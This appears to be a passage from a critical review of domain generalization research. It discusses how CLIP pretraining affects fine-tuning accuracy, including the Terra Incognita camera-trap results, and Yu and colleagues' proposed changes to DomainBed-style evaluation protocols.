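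They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many of these had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, because these often contained the class name as written text. They then split the rest at 0.21, the point where the accuracy of existing methods began to rise sharply, so the threshold is partly a judgment call. The table gives average accuracies on the two groups. CLIPood and MIRO are fine-tuning methods that keep the model close to its pretrained version.

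| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Model also trained on the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Every method did much worse on the poorly matched images. Some of the drop occurred because those images are harder, since even the model trained on the test domain lost 15 points. A fairer measure is how far each method falls short of that model. CLIPood falls short by 6.3 points on well-matched images and 18.7 on poorly matched ones.

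Much of that shortfall comes from one dataset, Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs introduced by Beery and colleagues. On its poorly matched images, CLIPood scored 19.9%, while the model trained on the test cameras scored 83.2%. Without Terra Incognita, the average shortfall is only 0.4 points on well-matched images and 7.6 on poorly matched ones. Fine-tuned CLIP models can therefore come close to the accuracy of a model trained on the test domain when CLIP already handles that kind of image well. They remain far behind on photographs from new cameras, where a much simpler network trained on the right data would probably do better.

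Fine-tuning CLIP on several domains with ERM also lowered its average accuracy, with a loss of 8 points on well-matched images. Camera traps were again an exception, with ERM raising accuracy from 36.8% to 42.0% on well-matched images and from 4.5% to 16.5% on poorly matched ones. Training on several domains seems most useful where the model still has the most to learn after pretraining.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining has already learned. This is plausible, but the split doesn't measure exposure. An image can match its label poorly because nothing like it was on the web, or because the object is small and surrounded by other things. In most of the datasets, images with larger objects had higher scores. The split also uses the same pretrained network the methods start from, so it partly sorts images by whether CLIP could already classify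 them. We would expect accuracy to differ between the groups even if exposure had no effect.

They also measured exposure more directly by finding the most similar image to each test image in LAION-400M, their CLIP model's pretraining data. This similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. Having a similar image in the pretraining data is evidently not enough, perhaps because its caption did not name the object or because the model did not learn to connect the name with the image.

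### Changing the benchmark

Prior exposure to the test domain was a concern even before CLIP became the usual starting point, because DomainBed's networks were already pretrained on labeled ImageNet photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that this pretraining leaks information about the test domain. They compared fine-tuning the whole network with retraining only its last layer, a method that relies more heavily on the pretrained features.

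On PACS photographs, retraining the whole network and retraining only the last layer were about equally accurate, at 97.4% and 97.7%. On PACS sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, retraining the whole network reached 77.1%, compared with 45.9% for the last layer alone. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer was more accurate on average, at 67.9% compared with 65.5%. Yu and colleagues infer that in many of these tests, the accuracy comes mainly from ImageNet and not from the training domains.

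They propose that benchmarks start from either random weights or *self-supervised* pretraining, which uses images without their labels. With self-supervised networks, retraining only the last layer no longer did better than fine-tuning the whole network. They take this as evidence of less leakage. It could also mean that the self-supervised features were less useful without fine-tuning, since a last layer trained on them did poorly everywhere. Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet also still exposes the network to the domain of photographs, through a million unlabelled examples.

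The change in pretraining does affect which methods rank highest. With one self-supervised network, RSC rose from seventh to second of ten methods, while Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, came first with every form of pretraining and without any. The ranking without pretraining was closer to the rankings with self-supervised networks (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60) than to the ranking with labeled pretraining (0.26). These correlations are imprecise because there were only ten methods.

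Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model on several new domains, to limit the gain from tuning settings on the test data. They measured this gain on NICO++, a collection of photographs grouped by background or conditions, such as grass or dim light. Choosing settings by their accuracy on a single test domain raised the average score by 1.3 points for one group of three domains and 0.5 points for another. Choosing the same settings for all three domains in a group reduced the gains to 0.7 and 0.1 points.
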